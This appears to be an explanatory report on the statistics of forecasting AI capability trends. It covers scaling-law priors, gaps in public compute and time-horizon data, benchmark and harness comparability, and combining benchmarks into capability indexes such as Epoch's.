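A forecaster can account for breaks that can't be inferred from the data by stating a prior over how often they occur and how large they are. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built such a prior for scaling laws by writing a program that generates random curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. The team generated 1.6 million of these curves, cut each one off at some point and trained a neural network to predict the rest as a probability distribution. Given a few real measurements, the network returns a prediction and an interval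 in a single step.

On real scaling curves, the random breaks generally improved the forecasts. For a large collection of language-model curves, they raised the average log-likelihood, a score that is higher when forecasts give more probability to what happens, from 2.23 to 2.74. This means the forecasts gave the actual results about 1.7 times as much probability density, on a geometric average. On a smaller set of language curves with simpler shapes, the score fell slightly, from 2.92 to 2.82, because the prior allowed for complications that those curves didn't have.

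But the breaks in this test were nearly all in the past. Lee and colleagues allowed no further breaks in curves that were still falling at the cut-off. They argue that almost anything could happen after that point, so allowing for further breaks would produce very wide intervals and poor predictions. They included a future turn only for curves that were rising at the cut-off, because experience shows that such curves eventually come down again. In one of their examples, a curve that was falling at the cut-off later rose, and the interval missed the rise.

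That choice makes sense for a developer deciding whether a somewhat larger training run is worth its cost. It is less suited to forecasts of AI capability over several years, where a future break in the trend is one of the main risks the interval should cover. A simple prior can include such a break. Suppose horizons double every four months, and a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the pace will change once in the next two years. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the change would come after one year and would be equally likely to halve or double the pace.

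| Case | Probability | Doublings in two years | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 70% | 6 | 64-fold |
| Pace halves | 15% | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| Pace doubles | 15% | 9 | 512-fold |

A 90% interval then has to run from 23-fold to 512-fold growth, even before other sources of error are included, because the lowest and highest cases each have more than a 5% chance.

The 30% is hard to justify because METR's series shows only one well-known break in about seven years. If breaks arrive at random and at a constant average rate, a single break in seven years is compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from one every 280 years to four every five years. The chance of another within two years could then be anywhere from less than 1% to 80%. To narrow that range, a forecaster has to use the history of other technologies and argue that they are similar enough to AI.

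## Which data do forecasters lack, and how could they be collected?

The formulas for forecast intervals assume that the forecaster has a value on each axis for every model, and that all the scores measure the same thing. Costa tried to assemble such data for a forecast of AI milestones. He found that the public record couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions, so he published an audit of the record instead.

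### Seven models out of 62

Costa collected public data on 62 AI models up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed (the developer keeps the model's parameters private) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them). For each model, he looked for an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. The following breakdown is calculated from his totals.

| | Both numbers | Compute only | Horizon only |
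|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight models | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The record contains 43 compute estimates and 26 horizons, but only seven models have both and can be used in a regression of horizon on compute. The seven include no closed models from 2026, because none in the sample has a public compute estimate. Costa drew a line through the seven but doesn't treat it as a scaling law. Compute, algorithms, data and test methods could all have contributed to the rise in horizons, and seven models are too few to separate their effects.

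The cell for open-weight models is empty partly because he took his horizons from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but according to the forum post *louismegatron's shortform*, the older data set includes Chinese models while the newer one has none. A forecaster could find more than seven pairs by accepting horizons from the older suite, but would have to convert them to the new one.

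Costa's record has 71 quantitative results, mostly benchmark scores, from 16 sources, but 52 of the results (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa measured this concentration by squaring each source's share and adding up the squares, which gave 0.542. One divided by 0.542 is 1.85, so the record is about as varied as one drawn equally from fewer than two sources.

The 52 results seem to be the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 models. METR reads both of a model's horizons off a single fitted curve, so it would be fairer to count each model once. METR's share would then fall to 26 of 45, or 58%, but the data would still depend heavily on one set of tasks. If those tasks make recent models look more capable than they are, all 26 horizons share the error, but a standard regression formula treats them as 26 independent pieces of evidence.

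The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose models for their importance and their relevance to his planned analysis, and he lists four that he knows are missing. A different selection would give different percentages, but it would probably also have gaps in training compute data, because many developers of closed models don't publish it.

### What non-random gaps do to a regression

If the models without a compute figure were a random selection, leaving them out would make the estimated slope of capability against compute less precise but still right on average. The slope would also be right on average if developers withheld the figure for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, as long as the true relation is a straight line. The forecaster would then have no data above that amount. The slope is biased when disclosure depends on how capable a model is for its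 compute. That is plausible, because a company with a better training method has more reason to keep the figure secret.

In this invented example, two developers each train a model at two levels of compute.

| Training compute | Weaker model's horizon | Stronger model's horizon | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 units | 4 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |

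When the line is fitted to all four models, the horizon grows 8-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so the line predicts 8³, or 512 hours, at 1,000 units. If the developer of the 16-hour model keeps its compute secret, the line rises from 1 hour to only 4 hours over the first tenfold increase and predicts 64 hours at 1,000 units. If the 4-hour model is missing instead, the line predicts 4,096 hours. Collecting more models with the same pattern of secrecy would only narrow the interval around the wrong slope.

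Costa thinks the real gaps probably bias the fitted line, because disclosure varies with the developer, the date and whether the model is open. The seven complete pairs can't show the direction of that bias. A forecaster can at least assign each of the 19 closed models a plausible range of compute, refit the line using values from both ends of the ranges, and report how much the slope changes.

Evaluators also create gaps. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three reasons: some models were no longer available, some needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been so far behind the leaders at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. Excluding models that were far behind makes sense for a trend through the best model at each date, but it can bias the slope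 of a regression on compute because it removes models for having low horizons.

The most recent models may be missing because nobody outside the company knows of them. Infobae reports that the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was 1.9 times because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI.)

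Forecasters also lack data on some kinds of task. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. METR took a step towards filling this gap in November with its latest capability measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Tasks like this need expert graders for each new model, so long series of such scores will be expensive.

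### When a benchmark changes version

A longer series doesn't help if the benchmark changes partway through. To compare two versions, an analyst takes the models tested on both and fits a line:

new score = α + β × old score

For time horizons, both scores are logarithms. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. For seven models measured on both of METR's suites, Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave values between 1.13 and 1.28. A β of 1.206 means a doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models.

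METR's January figures show where the difference comes from.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The early models' horizons went down and the later models' went up. A line through these seven rows has a slope of 1.26. Costa's lower figure probably reflects a correction that shortened recent models' horizons most, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes. The link between two versions of a benchmark therefore also depends on the version of the analysis code.

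METR didn't re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 combines their scores on the old suite with later models' scores on the new one. On a line fitted to the scores in the table, a one-minute horizon on the old suite corresponds to about 21 seconds on the new one. If that held for the earliest models, the long-run doubling time would be shorter than METR's 196 days. But no model in the table has a horizon that short on the old suite, so the calculation is mainly a reason to re-test some weak models.

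Costa's other comparison uses six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a later test that has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning. In log-odds the slope is 0.976, close to 1, so the new test looks like it only shifts the scale. The slope is 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the scores, so whether the new test also stretches the scale depends on the units. Costa warns that the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

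Six or seven models are too few to settle such questions. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if it was at least about 25%. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure would take 31 shared systems for the METR suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, assuming the same scatter and the same spread of scores.

He recommends that evaluators choose a panel of models in advance, covering the range of old scores and several developers, and run all of them on both the old and new versions whenever the benchmark changes. At present, comparisons rely on whichever models happen to have both scores. A well-chosen panel can be much smaller, because the error in the slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the old scores. If the models were spread twice as widely as those in METR's table, about ten would be enough instead of 31. Their horizons could, for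 example, be evenly spaced on a log scale from about five seconds to seven hours.

METR says that one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, mainly because software breaks and people have to check suspicious successes. At that rate, testing 31 models one after another on a new suite would take 7 to 14 months, and testing ten would take 10 to 20 weeks. Open-weight models suit a panel because no developer can withdraw them, but the panel will also need closed models if those score highest.

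Shared tasks can also link two versions of a suite. About 115 of METR's tasks kept the same definition in both suites, so evaluators can compare models on those alone. Evaluators also should not change several things at once without checking their separate effects. METR replaced its evaluation software along with its tasks, but it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software. The horizons differed by no more than three minutes, which helped METR attribute most of the change in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

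### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. It scores AI models partly on how few actions they need compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two headline scores on the same private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

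ARC Prize obtained the scores with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote from one request to the next. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning, and the software condensed long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of these levels, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

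| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores also used different levels of effort. At the high setting, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points.

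Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. In log-odds, the gain from 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is 3.0, while the gain from 7.8% to 99.9% is 9.4. A forecaster who mixed the two harnesses would have tripled the apparent progress.

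A fixed correction for the harness wouldn't solve this, because there is no reason to expect the same gain for every model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, compared with 3.7 for Astra at maximum effort, though the two gains were measured on different sets of games.

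OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness because it tests every developer's model under the same conditions. Either approach can support a forecast, provided that every score in the series and the forecast's threshold are based on the same one. ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labelled.

### What a usable record contains

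*Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results. Each record stores the score, who ran the test, the exact model and its settings, how the score was computed and, where possible, the model's output on each task. For forecasting, each record should contain at least the following:

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting |
| Benchmark | Version, and which set of tasks |
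| Scaffold | Software, tools and memory settings, with version numbers |
| Inference budget | Limits on tokens, time and money for each task, and the actual cost |
| Attempts | Number per task, and whether one success is enough |
| Scoring rule | Who or what graded the answers, how cheating counts, and the version of the analysis code |
| Date | Model release, test and publication |
| Source | Who ran the test, and where the result first appeared |

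The number of attempts can turn a weaker model into an apparent equal. If a model solves a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 40%, two attempts give 64%. louismegatron uses this formula to argue that open Chinese models could match leading American ones on METR's old suite by trying twice. The formula overestimates success when p is an average across tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, for instance, METR found that the model failed about a third of them on every attempt, and more attempts would not help with those. Somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. The only reliable way to measure the effect of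 extra attempts is to record every attempt on every task.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists the source of a result as a required field but the time of the test as an optional one. For forecasting, dates should be required too. A back-test must use only scores that were public at the time of the imagined forecast, and nobody can identify those scores without publication dates.

### Small models and open databases

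Newer models in the public record usually have both more compute and better methods. Researchers can separate these effects by training a series of small models whose size and amount of training data they choose. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on four amounts of text. The 16 models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a sixtieth of GPT-3's training compute and less than 1% of the compute for the two larger models whose scores the team wanted to predict.

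They also saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, every 200 to 1,000 steps. This gave them about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy with little extra training. Consecutive checkpoints come from the same run and have seen nearly the same text, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent would make the intervals far too narrow, as with tasks from the same family.

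For a company planning a billion-dollar training run, 1% is $10 million, a modest price for an early estimate. Independent researchers usually can't pay that much, but they can study public series such as Pythia, which Costa praises for its many checkpoints and fixed order of training data. A bigger limitation is that small models fail completely at many of the tasks forecasters care about. Bhagia and colleagues note that models can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter until they have several billion parameters. A series of small models can show how loss and simple scores depend on compute, but it would reveal little about eight-hour programming tasks.

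Open databases are the easiest source of data for fitting a trend. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the table behind its combined capability index lists each model's score, interval, release date, developer and type of access. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* records that METR ran each model about eight times per task and slightly altered its scaffold for o1 and o1-preview. Epoch AI copies the time horizons from METR, so finding the same number in both places does not independently confirm it.

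Only a second organisation running its own tests can reveal an error in METR's programme, and such tests are expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra, for example, cost about $359,000 in total. A second programme could spend less by testing fewer models, as long as METR has also tested some of them.

### Human baselines

Task lengths and "human-level" thresholds both depend on data about people. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Although each game takes only about ten minutes, the sessions alone must have cost at least $57,500.

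Long professional tasks are much more expensive to time. At an assumed $100 an hour, having three people each complete the same 167-hour task would cost about $50,000 and take each of them a month. This is one reason so many of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times. Repeated timings are worthwhile because averaging four would cut a typical error from a factor of 3 to about 1.7. Evaluators can save money by starting with tasks on which current models succeed about half the time, because those tasks most affect the estimate of the 50% horizon.

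Evaluators should publish how long each person spent on each task, including people who failed. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If someone gives up after ten hours on a task that others finish in six, the task can take more than ten hours, but this average leaves that attempt out. With the individual records, a statistician could treat the ten hours as a lower bound on the time that person needed. Costa adds that evaluators should describe the participants' expertise, give them the same tools and time limits as the AI models, and document any exclusions.

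### Disclosure, secrecy and leaked tasks

Developers already know the missing compute figures and could supply them with almost no effort, but they object that the information would help competitors. The same concern affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

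METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is better than no access, but other forecasters can't refit a trend to data they haven't seen.

A rounded figure for training compute would be enough for forecasters. If models are spread over four orders of magnitude of compute, rounding each model's compute to the nearest half order of magnitude (a factor of about 3) changes the fitted slope by less than 2%. A competitor would learn little from the rounded figure about how the developer trained the model.

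Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the selection problem, because each company decides what to release. Naam's criticism of benchmark trends relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google, and he says he used little from Anthropic because it hadn't released equally detailed data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and report such indicators. Under a common rule, whether a number was published would no longer depend on whether the company liked it, although outsiders would still have to check that companies measured the same thing.

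Any plan to publish more about the tests risks leakage. If tasks or full transcripts reach a model's training data, its later scores won't measure the same thing as earlier ones. Running a test can also expose the tasks, so METR uses outside hosts for open-weight models only if the hosts keep no data from its private tasks.

Evaluators can publish the result of every attempt without publishing the tasks. METR keeps most of its suite private but releases its raw results and analysis code, which allowed Moss to fit other curves to the same data. But outsiders can't spot impossible requirements or faulty scoring in tasks they can't read, so private suites need independent reviewers who agree to keep the tasks confidential.

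Replacing tasks regularly also limits leakage, but evaluators have to link each new version of the test to the old one. The tasks the versions share for this purpose stay in use the longest, so they have the most time to leak. Evaluators can check for this by comparing each new model's results on the shared tasks with its results on fresh tasks that take people equally long. If the gap in favor of the shared tasks is much larger than it was for earlier models, evaluators should suspect a leak and stop using those tasks to link versions.

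## Can many benchmarks be combined into one scale?

Tracking a trend over several years requires a measure that works for both the first and last models, and few benchmarks last that long. Most benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, saturated in about 14 months. The best score when it launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*; rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

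The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. But a score of 5% on the first set meant solving two or three problems, and 97.6% on the second meant solving all but one. The test couldn't separate weak models from very weak ones at first and is now saturated, so a forecaster who relied on Tier 4 alone would have about a year of useful data.

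### From scores to a scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many short-lived benchmarks into one long series. It uses the formula of an item response model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument. The difficulty is the ability at which the instrument is most sensitive, and the slope determines how wide a range of abilities it covers. With a slope of 1, a score rises from 12% to 88% as ability grows by 4 units. With a slope of 4, the same rise takes 1 unit, so the benchmark saturates sooner.

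The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, then used least squares to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend.

As in other item response models, the zero point is a convention. The size of the unit is also a convention, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes changes no predicted score. The team fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

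### Two benchmarks that share a model

In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a mock mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. In log-odds, those scores are 1.27 and −1.45. If we set the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME to 0 and assume that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, GPT-5 mini has an ability of 1.27 and FrontierMath has a difficulty of 1.27 + 1.45, or 2.72. The table adds two invented models that each took only one of the tests.

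| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | not tested | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 19% | 1.27 |
| Newer model | not tested | 40% | 2.31 |

The newer model is 3.16 units ahead of the older one, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 3% on FrontierMath for the older model and 91% on OTIS Mock AIME for the newer one.

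This comparison depends entirely on GPT-5 mini, the only model tested on both benchmarks. If it had scored 14% on FrontierMath instead of 19%, the benchmark's difficulty would be 3.08, and every model with only a FrontierMath score would move up by 0.37 units. Estimating the slope requires a second shared model. Suppose one scores 60% on OTIS Mock AIME and 10% on FrontierMath. The two shared models would then be 0.86 apart in log-odds on OTIS Mock AIME and 0.75 apart on FrontierMath, giving FrontierMath a slope of 0.75/0.86, or 0.87.

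Many models in the full fit have scores on more than one benchmark, which links the benchmarks to each other. These links are weakest at the top of the scale, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone team thinks its method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks.

### The growth rate and a three-year forecast

Among models that set a record when they came out, ability grew by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's growth is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

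To make the units easier to interpret, the team compared abilities with METR's time horizons and fitted

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in log time horizons. It implies that a gain of 0.55 units, which takes about a year, multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

Extending the line by three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper converts this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours for an ability of 4.4 and 2,800 for 4.5. The forecast would then be about 71 working weeks of 40 hours. Confusing the two kinds of week would cause an error of two doublings, or eight months of progress.

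The upper end of the interval also looks too low. If the slope is 0.67 instead of 0.55, ability is 0.36 units higher after three years and the time horizon is 3.8 times longer, or 64 weeks.

The team ran one back-test, fitting a line to data up to the start of September 2024. They deliberately chose the hardest starting date. The line slightly underestimated capability over the following year. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. When the team added the sparse data from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42 and the back-test's error grew.

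### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same method to new data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's overview. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

This allows a rough check on the three-year forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the index, so the forecast rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Adding ten months of growth at that rate to GPT-5's score from August 2025 gives 161 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out. The forecast was close, but ten months is a short test of a three-year forecast, and the team had already seen the first few of them.

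The current trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. Extending it to 1 January 2027 gives 170, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record model is 166 to 176. Epoch AI calculates the interval by refitting the line to 500 bootstrap versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around the line. The interval assumes that the straight line continues.

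Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, old scores can change when new data arrive. In an edition with data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. With the September 2026 data, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 and GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead at 153.3. Forecasters who predict that a model will reach 170 should therefore specify which edition they will use to check the prediction.

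### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI used the December 2025 edition, extended back to late 2021, to test whether the pace of progress had changed. It compared a single straight line through 17 record scores with two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. In about 80% of resampled datasets, the two lines did better than the single line on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

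The Rosetta Stone paper found a break in about the same month, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. But its detector is unreliable on its own, since it reported a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did include smooth curves. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared their predictions for the following six months. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, worked best for the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the results don't establish a precise growth rate.

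The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models to compare against. The three measures that did show a speed-up rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

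The timing also counts against the idea that reasoning models caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend in time horizons to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. Epoch AI's break in April also comes before that release. The method may explain part of this. It fits two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September would pull the break earlier.

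The scores themselves give some support to an earlier start. The record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 3.5 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. But GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide, so these differences are too small to establish the date.

### Several factors instead of one

An earlier method keeps more than one number for each model. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between models, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Suppose one model scores 80% on coding and 40% on vision, while another scores 40% and 80%. Their totals are the same, but a second component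 that subtracts vision from coding gives +40 for the first model and −40 for the second.

The Rosetta Stone paper describes work in which a handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. Within some model families, these components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Forecasters could therefore estimate a scaling law from existing models, without paying to train a series of their own. The four-skill model by Cai and colleagues takes a similar approach.

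The drawback is that forecasters need to know each model's training compute, which many developers of closed models keep secret. Ordinary principal component analysis also requires a score for every model on every benchmark, whereas the Rosetta Stone method works when four-fifths of those scores are missing.

The Rosetta Stone paper did use compute in a separate analysis of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of ability, equal to about eight months of progress at the frontier. By comparing this gain with the progress of record-setting models, the paper estimated that better methods alone add 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If training compute stopped growing, the central estimate for three years of progress would fall from 1.65 units to 0.9.

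### Uneven abilities

A single number can't show that one model is better at coding and another at vision. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, where Google's Gemini models do better than predicted. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data and found that the first component matched general ability. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

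GPT-6 Astra is another example. noze points out that the model saturates several benchmarks but, in the same tables, ranks last on Humanity's Last Exam and fourth on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the company Artificial Analysis.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose faster than growth in general ability can easily explain. They went from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, a gain of about 6.6 in log-odds. At 0.55 units a year, general ability grew by only 0.64 units in that time, so the benchmark would need a slope of about 10 log-odds per unit of ability to account for the gain. Some of the rise may come from the corrected problems, but models may also have improved faster at hard mathematics than at other things.

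A single number still explains, on average, 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and acknowledges in its FAQ that a specialised model can score low on the general index while being very capable in its own field. The general index is therefore better for forecasting average progress than for forecasting the score on one test. For a benchmark that doesn't follow the general pattern, the Rosetta Stone paper suggests extending that benchmark's own data.

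### Who chooses the benchmarks?

The choice of benchmarks affects what "general" ability means. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the fit, even though the questions haven't changed.

A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks around the models they expect to test. Many recent benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are also the main strengths of reasoning models. As these benchmarks are added to the index, the ability it measures may shift towards what the newest models do best. Some of the speed-up in 2024 could then come from the change in benchmarks. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, so the similar speed-up in time horizons is weaker confirmation than it looks.

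The Rosetta Stone paper refitted the scale 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out. The growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits. This shows that no single benchmark determines the result, but it doesn't answer the objection that the benchmarks are weighted towards reasoning, because a random selection of them would be too.

In another, more relevant test, they compared benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with benchmarks that none had. Models looked 0.12 units more able on the reported ones. The difference equals less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against developers inflating the scale by training for particular tests, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards reasoning in both groups of benchmarks.

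Readers who disagree with the selection of benchmarks should be able to replace it. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it planned to let users choose their own. A forecaster could then leave out the mathematics and coding tests and report how much the slope changes. However, scores from different selections can't go on the same graph. According to a third-party profile, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

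### A straight line or an exponential?

Epoch AI says that its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The data can't confirm this. Define a new measure of ability, K, as e^C, and write K₀ for e^D. The Rosetta Stone formula becomes

odds of the score = (K / K₀)^α

This formula has the same form as METR's for time horizons. It predicts exactly the same benchmark scores as before, but an ability that rose linearly on the old scale, by 0.55 units a year, grows exponentially on the new one, by 73% a year.

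When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The next table assumes that this holds at every score and that a score of 150 corresponds to a time horizon of two hours.

| Index | Time horizon | Gain in points | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 hours | | |
| 155 | 4 hours | 5 | 2 |
| 160 | 8 hours | 5 | 4 |
| 165 | 16 hours | 5 | 8 |

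Neither column of gains is the true amount of progress. Even the number of index points per doubling of the time horizon is uncertain. On METR's older suite, GPT-5's horizon was 7.4 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 20-point difference between them on the index works out at seven points per doubling. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at five points per doubling and every 6 months at seven.

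Some claims hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind, and rescaling the index without reordering the models would not change that gap.

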